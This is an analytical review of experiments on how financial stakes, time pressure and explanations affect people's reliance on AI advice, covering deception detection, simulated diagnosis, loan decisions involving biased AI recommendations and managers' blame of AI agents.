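Haduong and Smith first published their experiment on stakes as *Raising the Stakes: Performance Pressure Improves AI-Assisted Decision Making*. In that version, 85 online workers judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or written to deceive, then saw an AI's verdict and could revise their answer. Some received fixed pay, while others expected to lose part of a bonus for each mistake.

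People who lost 80 cents per mistake accepted helpful advice more often than people on fixed pay (p = 0.008), but the effect was tiny, at 0.023 on a scale from −1 to 1. People who lost 10 cents per mistake resisted harmful advice less often than those on fixed pay. Overall accuracy was 49% with deductions and 48% without, about the same as tossing a coin.

The results in the latest version, with 302 participants, no longer support the original title. Each participant judged reviews under three payment schemes: a bonus for right answers, a deduction for wrong ones, and a bonus with a limit of 30 seconds per review. Some participants saw no explanation, some saw highlights on the words that had influenced the AI, and some saw a short text by ChatGPT. The researchers had told ChatGPT which verdict to justify, so its text did not describe how the AI had reached its answer.

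The table compares the deduction and the time limit with the plain bonus, for people who saw the same kind of explanation.

| Explanation | Deduction for wrong answers | Bonus with a time limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | Little change in accepting helpful advice; worse at resisting harmful advice | The same |
| Highlighted words | Better at accepting helpful advice; no change in resisting harmful advice | Worse at both |
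| ChatGPT text | Worse at both | Worse at both |

Only the combination of highlights and deductions improved reliance, and it mostly made up for a shortfall under the plain bonus, where people with highlights had accepted helpful advice less often than people with no explanation. With the deduction, people with highlights accepted helpful advice more often, but no more often than people who saw no explanation under the plain bonus. The paper doesn't list this improvement among its statistically significant differences.

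Only the ChatGPT group showed significant differences between payment schemes. These people resisted harmful advice less often with the deduction (p = 0.016 after correction for multiple tests) and with the time limit (p = 0.009), and accepted helpful advice less often with the time limit (p = 0.028). ChatGPT's texts had improved both kinds of reliance under the plain bonus, so this group's reliance had more room to get worse. Haduong and Smith suspect that the threat of a deduction made people more sceptical of explanations that sounded generic. That could explain why they accepted helpful advice less often, but not why they gave in to harmful advice more often.

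The deduction made people try harder. They spent 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the advice, but their accuracy hardly changed. Many said they had looked for typos or specific details, and several admitted to guessing. More effort won't help much if people have no reliable way to recognise a fake review.

The 30-second limit made people rush even though they had plenty of time. Under the limit, people in the two groups with explanations accepted helpful advice less often and harmful advice more often, so they must have become worse at telling the two apart. Haduong and Smith compare the effect of the limit to "choking", when people perform worse because they are anxious to do well, and conclude that participants relied more on the AI. One participant did report going along with it, but greater reliance would also have made people accept helpful advice more often.

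In a regression across all groups, accuracy fell by about 3% of its previous level with each step in "pressure" (the paper's interval, slightly different from the usual 95% one, is 1% to 5%). The regression uses a single number for all three payment schemes, apparently treating them as equal steps on one scale. It therefore doesn't separate the effect of the deduction from that of the time limit, which seems to have reduced accuracy more.

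### Thinking longer about a dangerous disease

Johnson raised the stakes in a different way and expected this to make people rely less on wrong advice. Fifty-two online participants judged from simulated X-rays whether creatures built from eight blocks had a bone disease. A creature was ill if it had at least two symptoms from a list. Participants judged 40 images without AI, then judged the same images in a different order with an AI's recommendation. The AI was correct for 28 of the 40 images.

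The two groups had different bonuses and heard different descriptions of the disease:

| | Low stakes | Raised stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Promised bonus | £1.50 | £4.50 |
| Accuracy needed for the full bonus | 75% | 90% |
| Accuracy at which the reduction ended | 60% | 75% |
| Disease | Mild, with low-risk treatment | Life-threatening, with invasive treatment and a warning on the screen |

These rules gave the raised-stakes group a strong reason not to follow the AI blindly. Following every recommendation would have made a participant right 70% of the time. If the bonus shrank evenly to zero, that would have earned £1 in the low-stakes group and nothing in the other. (In the end, everyone received £4.50.)

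With AI support, the raised-stakes group took longer over each diagnosis than the low-stakes group (d = 0.44) but was no more accurate. They also made more wrong decisions when the AI was wrong, a small to medium difference (r = 0.27). They resisted a median of 33% of harmful advice, compared with 42% in the low-stakes group, a difference that was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.054). The groups accepted similar shares of helpful advice, 67% and 61%.

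Johnson then examined how people's response times related to what they did with the advice. The table shows how the odds of a good response changed when someone took one standard deviation longer. A value below 1 means a good response became less likely. The second row combines the low-stakes figures with the estimated differences between the groups.

| | Accepting helpful advice | Resisting harmful advice |
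|---|---|---|
| Low stakes | 0.58 | 3.09 |
| Raised stakes | 0.84 | 0.99 |

In the low-stakes group, people who took longer were more likely to stick to their own answer, whether it was right or wrong. In the raised-stakes group, taking longer was almost unrelated to resisting harmful advice. The difference between the groups for harmful advice (3.09 versus 0.99) is statistically credible, while the difference for helpful advice could be due to chance.

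Johnson's summary goes further, describing participants as deferring more to wrong advice the longer they took. The estimates don't support this for the raised-stakes group, because an odds ratio of 0.99 means practically no change. Extra time seemed to help when the stakes were low, but the raised-stakes group didn't get that benefit.

Even that benefit may not come from thinking, because nobody assigned people to take more or less time. People may take longer over images they find hard or recommendations they already doubt. They also gave their first answers in a separate round, so they might have changed some answers even without advice.

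The raised-stakes group also may not have felt that more was at stake, since both groups gave the importance of the diagnosis a median rating of 5 out of 5. The bonus, the required accuracy and the description of the disease changed together, so any of them could have caused the extra time or the extra errors.

The maze experiment may have had the opposite result because its errors were easier to confirm. By contrast, looking longer at an ambiguous creature may only make someone less sure of their diagnosis. Johnson suggests that uncertainty under pressure led participants to defer to the AI, possibly to share responsibility for the decision, but the experiment did not measure how responsible they felt.

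### Choosing not to know why

A financial stake can also give people a reason to avoid an explanation. In Chan's loan experiment, people were more likely to overrule the AI if they learned that it had penalised a borrower for their race or sex, but many chose not to find out.

*Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) describes an experiment in which 2,512 participants reviewed requests for $10,000 from pairs of unemployed borrowers. The AI put one borrower's chance of default below 10% and the other's above 90%. Participants could approve both loans or follow the AI and approve only the safer one. The loans were real, and the lender would act on the answers of participants drawn at random.

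Chan (2025) describes the main comparisons in *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment*, the plan registered before the study. Some participants received a bonus that did not depend on repayment, while others had a direct stake in repayment. Some read a hint that the explanation might involve financial factors, while others read that it might involve demographics. Another version replaced the borrowers' race and gender with whether their phone numbers were odd or even.

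About 80% of participants chose to see the AI's prediction, but only about 45% chose to see the explanation, according to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*. Participants with a stake in the loan's repayment were more likely than the others to look at the prediction and less likely to look at the explanation. A third-party summary of Chan's paper puts the difference for explanations at 8.8 percentage points, and gives the bonuses as a fixed 50 cents or $1 if the loan was repaid.

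The gap almost vanished when phone numbers replaced race and gender, and it also shrank when the explanation was described as purely financial. Chan interprets this as wilful ignorance. On this reading, people wanted the bonus and found it easier to take if they didn't know the recommendation was discriminatory.

The pattern could also come from a less guilty motive. Someone who has already decided to choose whatever earns the most has no use for an explanation, while someone with a fixed bonus may want to know whether the recommendation is fair before deciding. A purely financial explanation wouldn't help them judge fairness, so the gap would disappear under this motive too. It would help to know whether people with a stake in repayment change their decision when they have to see the explanation, since a change would show that it contained something that mattered to them.

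Money explains only part of the avoidance. The overall refusal rate was about 55% and the gap was about 9 points, so roughly half of the people with a fixed bonus must also have declined the explanation. Some may have found the prediction sufficient or not wanted to spend time reading.

Other participants could pay a cent to take a dollar from someone who had accepted a biased recommendation. According to the summary of Chan's paper, the penalties were 51% higher for people who had chosen not to learn whether race and gender played a part.

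People can also decline an explanation because they don't see how it would help. In Chan's second experiment, an AI had labelled a loan high-risk, possibly because the borrower had been out of work for two years. Participants then learned that the borrower had spent that time earning a professional certificate. This made the explanation more valuable, because if it showed that the label was based on the employment gap, they would have a reason to disregard the label. Yet the Harvard Business School AI Institute reports that the amount they would pay for the explanation fell by 25.6%. It rose, by 23.7%, only when someone walked them through why the explanation would help.

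An explanation offered on demand is a weak safeguard against discrimination, because the people who gain from following the AI are the least likely to open it. The explanation may still be useful even if few people click on it, and showing it to everyone would help somewhat. In the loan experiment, an explanation that revealed the role of race and gender raised the likelihood that people would treat the borrowers equally by 7.4 percentage points, or 40.6%, which implies a rise from about 18% to 26%. Most people still followed the AI, so a lender that wants to prevent discrimination would do better to have someone with no stake in repayment examine the model itself.

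### Blame and regret

If people can pass responsibility to an AI, raising the stakes may not make them more careful. *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026) tested this indirectly with more than 1,200 managers. Each manager had 20 minutes to review five documents that contained errors (HCAMag, *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*). Some were told the work came from an AI tool, some from an AI employee called ALEX-3, and some from a human employee called Alex.

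When the AI was presented as an employee, managers found 18% fewer errors. The share of accountability they assigned to an individual fell by 9 percentage points, while the AI's share rose by 8. This fits the idea that people check less when they feel less responsible, but the label could also have made managers expect better work. The experiment did not vary how serious the consequences of a mistake would be.

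*Public responses to disaster warnings from government versus AI* reports two online experiments with 599 residents of China. Participants trusted warnings from the government more than warnings from an AI, but when the two conflicted, they tended to follow the more severe one. Anticipated regret contributed to this tendency. Following the more severe warning is sensible when ignoring a real disaster would be much worse than preparing for one that never comes, even if people don't think that warning is more likely to be right.

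The evidence is mixed on whether high stakes turn people away from AI. A meta-analysis described in the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* found that people were more receptive to AI advice when the stakes were low or distant. But in *From collective human opinions to AI algorithms*, where 60 people judged the risks of health behaviours, a preference for human over AI advice disappeared when the threat was higher. Both results concern the choice between a human and an AI adviser, and someone who prefers a human may still accept an AI's answer when it is the only help available.

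### Small bonuses and real danger

Researchers can't put participants in real danger, so they usually pay them for right answers, often very little. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), a correct loan decision earned 4 cents and the largest possible bonus was 48 cents. As with the one-cent bonus in the mazes, checking the recommendation would earn participants so little that accepting it unchecked may be a reasonable use of their time. Their choices are therefore weak evidence of what a loan officer would do.

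Even a stake that researchers call high can be small. In the first version of Haduong and Smith's experiment, the "high-stakes" half lost 80 cents of a $2 bonus for each mistake, so three mistakes eliminated it. Someone guessing on all eight reviews would keep about 9 cents on average. In the "low-stakes" half, which lost 10 cents of a $1 bonus for each mistake, the same person would keep about 60 cents. Raising their accuracy from 50% to 60% would have earned them roughly 14 cents more in the high-stakes half and 8 cents more in the low-stakes half. The high-stakes penalty was eight times as large, but the reward for this improvement was less than twice as large.

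Even small payments can change behaviour, as they did in the maze and loan experiments. But more effort helped in some tasks and not in others, so a larger payment may not produce a larger improvement, since people might work harder at a check that doesn't work.

Financial penalties also don't reproduce many of the consequences that make a decision dangerous. An online participant can lose a bonus, but won't lose a licence or have to explain a mistake to a patient's family. Participants' general attitude to risk may not be much of a guide either. In the latest version of Haduong and Smith's experiment, the same people scored as risk-loving on one questionnaire and risk-averse on another.

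Field experiments can come closer to real stakes. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) worked with a large European savings bank to measure how far its customers followed investment advice from either AI alone or AI and a human together. Customers investing savings have more reason to care about the outcome than someone earning 4 cents an answer. But they risk financial loss rather than injury, and they bear that loss themselves, whereas the risks a doctor or a border officer takes fall mostly on other people.
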